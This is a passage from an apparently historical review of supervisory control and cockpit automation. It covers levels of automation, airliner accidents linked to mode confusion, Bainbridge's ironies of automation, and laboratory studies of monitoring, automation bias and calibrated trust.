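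Sending a picture only when the operator asked for one cut the number of pictures by a half to two-thirds. Operators took about the same time, and the method again encouraged them to move and wait. Verplank called the results preliminary. The simulation used a very simple vehicle and no currents, and a predictor's accuracy depends on how well it models the vehicle and the water around it.

### What the supervisor does

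The alternative was to have the vehicle's computer do more of the work. The person then had much the same role as in the cycle Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984.

Sheridan's group distinguished between sharing control and trading it. In Verplank's simulation, the operator shared control with a computer, which held the vehicle at a constant height while the operator steered. An operator who trades control hands the whole task to the computer and takes it back later.

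Thurston Brooks, a master's student, built a system that let an operator trade control with a mechanical arm. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) describes it as a system for supervisory manipulation. To teach the arm to remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed its hand on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered the remaining steps. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, let go and started again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. The arm performed the sequence relative to its starting position, so one program could work for a nut at any angle.

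With a delay on the link, an operator doing this by hand would have had to wait after every pull. With the program, the arm tested the force itself and the operator needed to give only one order. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. But the arm had moved while the stick stayed where the operator had left it, so the system had to realign the two before manual control could resume.

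### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation for a single decision, from a person choosing everything to a computer choosing everything. The table condenses the levels and illustrates them with a submersible that has to get round a wreck.

| Level | Who does what | At the wreck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to giving the computer an action to carry out | The operator chooses a route and enters it |
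| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer lists three clear routes |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | It lists all three and recommends the left-hand one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | It selects the left-hand route, and the operator decides whether to steer it |
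| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The submersible goes left once the operator agrees |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | It goes left after 20 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | It goes left, then reports this |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | It goes left, and the operator has to ask which way it went |
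| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know | It goes left, and reports this only if it hits something |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the person | It may turn back, without reporting this either |

The original table was three pages long, and most later writers have shortened it. In one common version, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4.

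The most important change for the operator comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the machine goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the operator no longer has a say before the machine acts, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator finds out.

Delay can change a system's level of automation in practice. Suppose the submersible at 5,000 feet gives its operator 20 seconds to object. A picture of the wreck takes about 9 seconds to arrive and the objection takes another second to travel back, which leaves about 10 seconds to look and decide. If the designer had allowed only 10 seconds in total, the operator could not examine the picture and still stop the vehicle, so a system designed for level 6 would operate close to level 7.

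One machine can also work at several levels at once. Brooks's arm waited for an operator to start the program, but then checked automatically after each pull whether the nut was off. Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to describe a designer's options, not to provide a method for choosing among them. Critics later complained about this, and the dispute over levels continued into the design of automated cars.

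The study of supervised automation therefore grew out of remote manipulation as well as aviation. The theory of manual control came from measurements of gunners and pilots, but much of the theory of how people supervise computers came from attempts to work remotely on the Moon and the seabed. The two settings made different demands on the supervisor. Brooks's operator had a single job to follow and could stop the arm at any moment with a button, whereas an airline pilot on a long flight might have nothing to correct for hours and could not pause the flight to think. Sheridan and Verplank's levels specify when the computer informs the person, but do not address whether the person is still paying attention, which had worried Fitts and his colleagues in 1951.

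## Computers on the flight deck, 1972 to 1996

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, a new wide-body jet, was approaching Miami when the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was locked down did not come on. The controller sent the crew west over the Everglades at 2,000 feet, and they used the autopilot to hold that altitude while they investigated. The two pilots pulled out the lamp unit and had trouble putting it back together. The flight engineer climbed down to check the wheel.

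Meanwhile the autopilot had stopped holding the altitude. Investigators thought one of the pilots might have nudged the control column, which could cancel the altitude setting without switching off the rest of the autopilot. The cockpit voice recorder picked up a chime as the aircraft sank, but none of the crew reacted. A radar controller who saw the altitude falling on his screen asked how things were going, without mentioning the altitude. The aircraft flew into the swamp under full control, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

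Something similar had happened in 1959 to a Pan American Boeing 707 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disengaged at 36,000 feet, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet in a spiral before the crew recovered. In both aircraft, the failure was so gentle that nobody noticed it. Engineers had long considered it good for equipment to fail "gracefully".

### Why airlines automated, and what went wrong

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) used the Everglades crash, among other cases, to ask whether airlines should automate everything that engineers now could. Earl Wiener taught at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California.

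They identified three forces behind automation. Microprocessors had made it practical, and the goals were to improve safety and save money. Investigators attributed more than half of all accidents to human error. Jet fuel had risen from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents at the end of 1979, and automatic equipment could fly more economical climbs and descents. At one large US airline, a 3 per cent saving in fuel could have raised profits by 23 per cent, which implies a fuel bill nearly eight times the profit (0.23 / 0.03 ≈ 7.7).

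Wiener and Curry thought some of the new equipment had clearly made flying safer. After Congress required ground proximity warning systems in 1974, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain, far fewer airliners flew into the ground, although pilots complained about false alarms. But Wiener and Curry also identified seven kinds of problems.

| Kind of trouble | Case |
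|---|---|
| The equipment fails | An autopilot turned the wrong way at a checkpoint. The crew noticed immediately, but the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted |
| The equipment fails and the crew makes it worse | A Swift Aire crew shut down their one working engine in 1979 |
| The crew sets the equipment up wrongly | A crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one, and had to fly back to correct it |
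| The crew acts on a false alarm | A stall warning sounded during a takeoff at Denver in 1976. The crew braked and ran off the end of the runway |
| The crew ignores a true alarm | A captain landed 61 knots too fast at Rochester in 1978, after three ground proximity warnings |
| The crew stops monitoring | The Eastern crew in the Everglades |
| The crew loses skill | Copilots from the L-1011 needed extra training to become captains on the less automated Boeing 707 |

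When an engine fails, the crew "feathers" its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. Crews under pressure can shut down the wrong engine, so designers added an autofeather, which detects a loss of power just after takeoff and feathers that engine's propeller automatically. In March 1979, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the autofeather on a Swift Aire Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, and it feathered the right propeller although the right engine was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

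Unwanted feathering was not unusual on the Nord 262, but a single crash can't show whether the device did more harm than good, because nobody knew how many wrong-engine shutdowns it had prevented. Wiener and Curry argued only that designers, in trying to remove a human error, had moved it to a later step, where the crew had to interpret what the machine had done.

Their evidence of lost skill was weaker. It came from instructors, including a training manager whose airline had doubled its en-route training for these copilots. No accident report had yet listed a loss of flying skill as a cause. Many pilots regularly chose to switch off the autopilot to practise.

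Wiener and Curry also pointed out that alarms are a form of automation, because they take over the job of monitoring. Designers can therefore automate control, monitoring, or both. Crews face heavy work and fatigue if neither is automated, and boredom, complacency and declining competence if both are. Fitts and his colleagues had wanted people to do the work and machines to monitor it, but airlines were automating both. The 707 had 188 warnings and cautions, and the later 747 had 455.

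In their guidelines for designers and airlines, Wiener and Curry recommended automation that pilots could easily understand, that did the job the way pilots wanted, and that kept workload from peaking. Many pilots, for example, did not use the autopilot to follow ground-based navigation beacons because older models rocked the wings and made passengers uncomfortable. Wiener and Curry also recommended that airlines train pilots to monitor, test them on it, and expose them to every kind of alert. They acknowledged that some of this advice conflicted. They also suspected that a moderately reliable machine could be worse than an unreliable one because people would trust it too much. Experimenters later tested this idea in the laboratory.

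Wiener and Curry's most provocative suggestion was that cockpit automation might already have gone further than was best. They supported this with cases, not accident rates, and the rates of the next decade did not support it. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, reported that US airline accident rates had stayed level during ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft, and found no evidence that flying had become less safe. Wiener and Curry had a stronger argument that automation changes the errors people make without eliminating them.

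### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a more general argument. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was mainly concerned with process industries, such as chemical plants and power stations, where operators in a control room watch over a continuous process. She borrowed some examples from aviation. In her typical plant, a computer runs the process in normal conditions and a person takes over in abnormal ones. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

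1. Designers regard operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.
2. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. A formerly expert operator may now control the plant like a beginner, just when a fault demands more skill than usual.
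4. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people gain and keep by using it. The first operators of automated plants learned this by running plants manually, but their successors won't have that experience.
5. It requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to build one, and an operator who must act immediately has no time to do so.
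6. People can't watch effectively for rare faults over long periods, so the plant needs alarms. Then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed.
7. If designers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the system could do. The most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, so their operators may need the most training.

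The steps about skill, knowledge and the state of the plant are the strongest, because they rely on familiar facts about learning and memory. The step about monitoring goes further than its evidence supports. Bainbridge cited Mackworth to claim that nobody can stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour, but Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours. The last step has an exception that matters to pilots. A pilot can't recalculate the most economical descent in real time, but can see if the computer's descent leads into a mountain. Bainbridge allowed for this kind of check when she wrote that an operator could judge whether a decision was acceptable, though she doubted that people could do it well when the computer had been brought in to replace their judgement.

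Bainbridge's diagnosis carries over from industrial plants to aircraft better than her remedies do. She recommended that a plant shut down automatically if it is simple and cheap to stop, but gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that someone must stabilise instead. Her other proposals suit a cockpit well. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise in simulators, although instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has imagined. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and that computers use methods people can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient.

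Her paper became the standard statement of the problem. In a 2017 tribute that reused her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted about 1,800 works citing her paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's. Her argument, which many aviation researchers now quote, came largely from outside aviation. Strauch traced its background to work on process operators and to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, after which some managers and regulators wanted to remove operators altogether.

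### Pilots new to the Boeing 767 and 757

The Boeing 767 went into service in 1982 with a glass cockpit. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing had also designed a three-crew version in case unions or regulators insisted on it, and the change to two pilots came only months before certification. The new cockpit gave NASA a chance to study pilots while the equipment was still unfamiliar to them.

In *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, Curry (1985) studied the introduction of the 767 at three airlines. He attended their ground schools, interviewed about 20 pilots and 8 check pilots, and rode in the cockpit on about 40 ordinary flight segments. He also analysed questionnaires from 102 pilots (61 captains and 41 first officers) who volunteered during the first half of 1983. Half of them had flown at least 13,500 hours, but their median time in a 767 was only 100 hours.

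More than 86 per cent of the pilots enjoyed the aircraft more than older types, and 79 per cent said they used the automatic devices a lot because they found them useful. Forty-seven per cent agreed that automation reduced workload, and 36 per cent disagreed. Eighty per cent thought that pilots who overused automation would lose skill, but only 63 per cent worried about losing their own, perhaps because 87 per cent said they flew part of every trip by hand. Curry saw no sign of lost skill, but he had not tested for it, and the pilots had not yet flown the aircraft for long.

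The same pilots reported plenty of confusion:

- 25 of the 102 mentioned the way the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, worked with the autopilot and its speed and climb settings.
- 20 said the autopilot had turned the wrong way or failed to join a course.
- 19 had used the wrong control, usually by confusing the heading and speed knobs.
- 12 had seen the autopilot change mode without a command from them.

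Curry could not tell from brief written comments whether the cause was a fault, a wrong setting or a misunderstanding. The pilots often could not tell either, and some said they had never had time to find out.

From the jump seat, Curry saw a few pilots respond to these surprises by switching off the autopilot, flying by hand and then re-engaging the equipment. In at least six other cases the pilot tried new modes or settings, which either did not help immediately or made things worse. Curry thought pilots had learned this habit in training, where instructors wanted to see them operate the equipment. He recommended teaching them to turn the equipment off. One training captain told new captains to think of the automation as a crew member who was new to the aircraft, and to take over whenever they would take over from that person.

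*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, which has nearly the same cockpit as the 767. They too were enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage a flight. In a widely cited result, 55 per cent of the pilots surveyed said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft. *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener's summary of the research, added that pilots spent less time looking outside near airports and that crews needed to coordinate more closely than before.

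Airline pilots as a group held much the same opinions a decade later. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put 15 of Wiener's 36 statements, some slightly reworded, to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline in 1998. The 562 who sent usable replies had typically flown these aircraft for more than twice as many hours as Wiener's pilots. Their answers closely matched those of Wiener's pilots but were slightly more favourable to automation. The 1998 pilots with more experience of automation felt more comfortable with it. Four-fifths of the pilots who received the survey did not return it, so those with strong feelings may have been overrepresented.

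### One knob, different results

On at least four flights, Curry saw a surprise that shows how a capable pilot can misread a machine that is working correctly. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to 3,000 feet soon after takeoff, and it climbs fast. As it climbs, the engines run at a fixed power, and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. About 1,500 feet below the target, the autopilot "captures" the altitude and changes mode. It then adjusts the nose to level off at 3,000 feet, and the autothrottle controls the speed.

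The controller now clears the crew to 10,000 feet, and the pilot dials in the new altitude. If the pilot had done this before the capture, the aircraft would have kept climbing. Instead it levels off at 3,000 feet, and the engines throttle back to hold the speed set for departure, about 170 knots. The difference is due to a mode change a few seconds earlier, probably while the pilot was looking out of the window.

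Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied such problems in the flight management system, which includes the flight management computer, its keyboards and the panel where pilots select modes. Their 1992 paper, *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, collected difficulties that pilots had reported and observers had seen. Pilots said the system surprised them by changing mode without a command. It did so when it reached a target, as in the altitude capture, or to protect the aircraft, for example from flying too fast.

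Sarter and Woods then designed a simulated flight around the troublesome situations and gave it to 20 airline pilots, to find out what each understood about the system and whether they could keep track of it. They reported both studies in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993). The pilots handled standard tasks well, but even those with considerable airline experience had trouble following the system's behaviour in some situations and did not fully understand how its parts fitted together. Sarter and Woods attributed this partly to displays that hid what the system was doing.

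A simulator study of this size can show that such gaps exist among qualified pilots, but not how often they endanger a flight. It does explain how the gaps can persist for years, since a pilot who knows the usual way to do each job seldom meets a situation that exposes them.

The flight mode annunciator in the cockpit displays the current modes as short labels. Hutchins and his colleagues asked pilots whether they always consulted it. Several wrote in the margin that they did not, although they knew they should.

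### Strasbourg, Nagoya and Cali

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night over the Vosges mountains. A320 pilots used one knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, and a button to choose between the two modes. The display showed −3.3 for a descent of 3.3 degrees in angle mode, and −33 for 3,300 feet per minute in rate mode.

The two settings lead to very different descents:

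descent rate = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 145 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet per minute. The A320 descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, nearly four times as fast, which at that speed is an angle of about 13 degrees. It hit a ridge about a minute after starting down, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

French investigators thought the pilots had most likely meant to set an angle and forgotten to change the mode, or had set the wrong value, but they could not completely exclude a fault in the panel. The match between 3.3 and 3,300 is strong circumstantial evidence that the pilots confused the two modes.

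The altimeter and the vertical speed indicator showed the real descent. But the crew had changed their approach late and were busy lining up with the runway, and each pilot had fewer than 200 hours on the A320. The airline had not fitted a ground proximity warning system. Airbus later changed the window to show the descent rate in four digits, −3300 instead of −33, much as Fitts's generation had redesigned the altimeter.

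At Nagoya in April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. He pushed the control column forward to keep descending. The crew also engaged the autopilot, which followed the go-around mode and trimmed the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft was now far out of trim, and when the crew gave up the landing, it pitched up steeply and stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Learmount wrote in FlightGlobal that the recorders showed growing confusion and eventually panic. Airbus had already offered a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing hard on the column, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

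In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, in Colombia, when the crew accepted a more direct approach. They wanted the flight management computer to take them to a beacon called Rozo, so they entered R. The first beacon on the computer's list for that letter was Romeo, more than 100 miles away near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left towards it in the dark, while still descending. The crew took about a minute to realise something was wrong, and when they turned back there was a mountain in the way. They pulled up when the ground proximity warning sounded, but the speed brakes, wing panels that help an aircraft descend, were still extended. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

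The equipment did what its designers intended at Nagoya and Cali, and probably at Strasbourg, so an alarm that detects broken equipment would not have helped. In 1991 Billings had described this type of accident, in which automation works as designed but in a mode that is unsafe in the circumstances.

### Who has the final say

Airbus and Boeing took different positions on whether a computer may overrule a pilot. The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with full digital fly-by-wire control, in which computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. It also had what Billings calls envelope protection, which prevents pilots from flying outside set limits. In normal operation an A320 won't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777 of 1995, lets pilots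 exceed its limits. Past 35 degrees of bank the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further.

Boeing also linked the two pilots' control columns and made the throttle levers move when the autothrottle changes the power, so each pilot can see and feel what the other pilot and the machine are doing. In an Airbus the sidesticks move independently and the thrust levers stay still.

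A pilot avoiding a mountain in an A320 can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall, which is a strong argument for firm limits. But designers can't foresee every emergency, and a pilot might need to damage the aircraft to save it. Supporters of either design can cite a 1985 flight in which a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after the crew mishandled an engine problem. During the recovery they pulled about 5 g, which bent the wings, and landed safely. A 2.5 g limit would have made the pull-out slower and used more height, but a firm limit on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

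The three accidents of the 1990s do little to settle whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority. A 13-degree descent is well within the limits of an A320, and neither the A300 nor the 757 had protection that enforced such limits. The Nagoya accident came closest to a dispute over authority, because the pilot and the autopilot were pushing the aircraft in opposite directions.

### Principles for designers, and the 1996 report

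Charles Billings of NASA Ames wrote his guidelines when the US airlines' trade association had put automation first in its national plan for human factors research. The association complained that the industry had no scientific basis for dividing tasks between pilots and machines. NASA, the FAA and the industry had also discussed the design, training and procedures of automated flight decks at a 1988 workshop, and Norman and Orlady (1989) recorded the discussions in *Flight deck automation*.

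Billings was particularly concerned about backup devices that crews had come to depend on. Airliners have an alarm that sounds if a crew starts a takeoff with the flaps in the wrong position. The crews of a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas apparently did not check the flaps, the alarms did not sound, and both aircraft crashed. Billings suggested that years of dependable alarms might have affected how carefully the pilots checked.

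He started from the fact that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, and reasoned from there:

- Since pilots are responsible, they must be in command.
- To command effectively, they must be involved.
- To be involved, they must be informed about what the automation is doing.
- They must be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably.
- The automation must also monitor the pilots.
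- Pilots and machines must each know what the other intends to do.

Designers should also automate a function only when they have a good reason. By these principles, the altitude capture on the 767 was not predictable enough and did not keep pilots adequately informed. The window at Strasbourg also gave the crew too little information, and the computer at Cali had no way to detect that the crew meant Rozo. But the principles don't settle how to balance aims that conflict. Billings wants the pilot to be in command and the aircraft to resist error, and a firm limit on bank angle makes the aircraft more resistant to error but somewhat reduces the pilot's command.

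In 1996 a team appointed by the FAA reported on how crews work with modern flight decks. According to Learmount's summary, the team found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do, how it worked and how it would behave. The team criticised training and the lack of official guidance for cockpit designers. Its main example of a trap for crews was mode confusion. It wanted changes to the whole system instead of separate fixes after each accident. Woods, a technical adviser on the report, described the effect on pilots: "increased automation creates new knowledge and skill requirements" (reprinted in AIN, 2008).

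The team also found that pilots disagreed widely about which mode to use in each phase of flight, and about whether to use the automation or switch it off when something unusual happened. Eleven years earlier, Curry had recommended training on that last question.

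## Experiments on monitoring and reliance, from 1979

Accident reports and pilot surveys could show that crews lost track of their automation, but they were less useful for explaining why. At Strasbourg, the crew was busy, new to the aircraft and looking at a misleading display. Researchers in a laboratory could hold most of these conditions constant and change one, which let them be more confident about causes. But most of them tested students on small simulations, so it was less certain that airline crews would behave the same way.

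### Controlling or only watching

Early studies conflicted on whether pilots notice a failure sooner when they are flying or when they are watching the autopilot fly. In 1969 Laurence Young reported that people who watched somebody else control a system took two to five times as long to notice a change in its behaviour as the person controlling it. Arye Ephrath later found the opposite in simulated landings. In one of his studies, run with Renwick Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility. According to *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's 2019 review of this research, the pilots caught every failure in the part of the control that the autopilot was handling but missed some in the part they were flying by hand.

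Wickens and Kessel tried to explain the conflict in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (1977), which appeared in a journal in 1979. Five students from the University of Illinois's basic flying courses used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The stick normally controlled mainly the cursor's speed, but at unpredictable moments the computer made it control mainly the acceleration, which is much harder. The student had to pull a trigger on noticing the change, and an undetected change ended after about six seconds. In other trials a simulated autopilot followed the target and the student only watched. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot so that its errors were about as large as the student's own.

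Each student faced 30 failures in each of six conditions, either controlling or watching, with no second task, an easy one or a hard one. The students noticed failures considerably faster when they were controlling. But with no second task, the five students caught an average of only about 48 per cent of the failures when controlling, and about 69 per cent when watching. Watching also produced slightly more false alarms. After allowing for these, Wickens and Kessel described the controllers as only slightly less accurate. The experiment therefore supports the common claim that watching makes people slower to notice a failure, but it does not show that they miss more failures.

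Wickens and Kessel thought the controllers were getting information from their own hands. When the cursor began to respond differently, the controllers adjusted their movements within a second or two and could feel themselves doing it. Recordings showed the stick moving faster soon after a failure, before the controllers reported it. This could also explain the conflict between Young's and Ephrath's results. Young's failures changed how the system responded, so the controller had to adjust. Ephrath's failures pushed the aircraft gradually off its path without requiring a new way of flying, so the pilots got little information from their hands.

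A later test did not support this explanation. Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted movement with one that moved freely. They expected people to detect failures less well with the free-moving stick because they could feel less, but according to Gawron, detection was no worse.

### Experience that carries over

The five students had alternated between controlling and watching, so anything they learned by controlling could have helped them watch. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, reported a new version in 1978 with separate groups. One group controlled for three days and then watched for three, another did the reverse, and a third watched for all six. Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed in one score:

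score = 10 × accuracy − seconds taken

Accuracy here runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Someone with an accuracy of 0.9 who took 3 seconds would score 6, and someone who guessed after 5 seconds would score 0.

The advantage of controlling was about five times as large as in the first experiment. People who watched did about as well as before, and people who controlled did much better. Controlling first made people better at watching afterwards, but three days of watching did not help the group that went on watching. People who moved from watching to controlling had a small advantage at first, which disappeared by the second day. In the published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) concluded that monitors with manual experience relied on different information from those without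 it.

This result supports Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run the plant by hand. The experiment involved only 18 male students over six days and does not show how long the benefit lasts, which is the more important question for a pilot who flew by hand for years before moving to a glass cockpit.

How a system fails can matter as much as who is controlling it. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study of autopilot failures during final approach. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly drifted. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift. In another simulator study, in 1997, pilots reacted to a violent roll within 5 seconds, but some took more than four minutes to notice that an attitude indicator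 was gradually becoming wrong, a gentle failure like the one the Everglades crew had faced.

### A machine that is always equally reliable

Wiener and Curry suspected in 1980 that people would trust a fairly reliable machine too much. Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America tested how reliability affects monitoring. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults did three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a symbol centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges.

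Sixteen gauge faults occurred in each ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, it lit a red warning and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved and press a key.

For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) in every block for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had to catch the same number of faults on average.

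The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block the group with changing reliability caught more of the faults that the computer had missed, and from the fifth block on it caught over 80 per cent. The group with constant reliability stayed well below that. For the last 20 minutes Parasuraman and his colleagues switched off the computer's detection. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

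Parasuraman and his colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who meet something repeatedly in the same form stop questioning their first view of it. In the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 56 or 87.5 per cent of the faults. This did not support a simple version of Wiener and Curry's idea, in which people watch less carefully as a machine gets better. In a later experiment, however, Parasuraman and others found that people missed more failures when the automation was more reliable. Both levels in the 1992 experiment were far below what a pilot expects of an autopilot, so neither experiment is much evidence about equipment that fails once in several years.

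In the 1993 journal version, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap between the groups became substantial after about 20 minutes. People who had only the gauges to supervise detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Mackworth's watchers had declined with nothing else to do, but Parasuraman's did badly only when they had other work, as is more usual in a cockpit. Gawron reports that in a similar study people caught 70 per cent of engine faults when they did the whole job themselves but under 40 per cent when they supervised a computer, and that pilots also did badly, catching under 60 per cent.

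### Taking over after the machine fails

After noticing that a machine has failed, a person has to take over the decisions it had been making. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this step with a navigation task in which people chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. In the five arrangements tested, the person decided alone, the program advised, the program acted once the person agreed, the program acted unless the person objected, or the program decided everything. Then the program failed and people had to decide for themselves.

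People who had been out of the loop took longer to reach a decision, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Keeping people partly involved reduced this loss of awareness. Those who had relied on the program could still report the facts in front of them, but understood less well what those facts meant for their journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working out decisions to receiving them. That explanation fits the results, though the experiment measured only the outcomes of people's thinking.

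In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley called the general problem the "automation conundrum", in which adding automation and making it more reliable lowers the operator's situation awareness and makes a successful takeover less likely. Bainbridge had reached much the same conclusion by reasoning in 1983, and Endsley could cite several decades of experiments to support it.

### Following bad advice

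Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. In a commission error, someone follows the aid's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. The Northwest crew at Detroit may have made an omission error when the flap alarm did not sound.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment using a simulated flight. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid, which was highly but not perfectly reliable, monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. All the students could check the instruments, which showed the true situation.

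When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded about 59 per cent of the time, while students with only the instruments responded to about 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two times in three. These figures cover only the moments when the aid was wrong. An aid that is nearly always right could still prevent more errors than it causes, and whether that makes it worth using depends on how serious the remaining errors are.

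Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information, and made fewer errors. That comparison came after the fact, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, so an investigator who relies on a crew's memory could wrongly conclude that the crew had checked.

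Gawron describes a Dutch experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults in a ship's systems, each using one of two aids. With one aid, students entered readings as it worked towards a diagnosis. The other did the whole diagnosis itself. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had entered readings worked through problems more systematically.

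### Too much trust and too little

By the mid-1990s researchers had accumulated many examples of people relying on machines when they shouldn't, and refusing to rely on them when they should. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted them into four terms in *Humans and Automation* (1997):

- Use is a person's choice to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions.
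- Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little, commonly because its alarms sound falsely.
- Abuse is the mistake of designers who automate a function, or managers who introduce the result, without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse encourages misuse and disuse, so some errors that appear to belong to the operator began with the designer.

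They explained disuse partly by base rates, meaning how often the condition an alarm is designed to detect occurs. Suppose a dangerous condition is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of real cases but sounds falsely on 1 per cent of the other occasions. In 100,000 occasions, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 real cases and sound falsely on 999 of the 99,900 safe occasions. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, will be genuine. A crew that ignores this alarm will usually be right, but could ignore a genuine warning and fly into a mountain. The designer can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more real cases.

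In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See proposed an explanation of why people rely on automation too much or too little. They defined trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. People base this trust on what the machine has done, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. Trust influences behaviour but does not determine it. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly by hand for practice, and an overworked pilot may use equipment he distrusts.

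Lee and See wanted trust to match what the machine can do, which they called calibration. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Trust should also change by the right amount when the machine's ability changes, and apply to the right part of the system at the right time. A driver might sensibly trust lane-keeping on a dry motorway and distrust it in snow. Designers should therefore aim for appropriate trust, not as much as possible, by showing how the machine works and where it is likely to fail.

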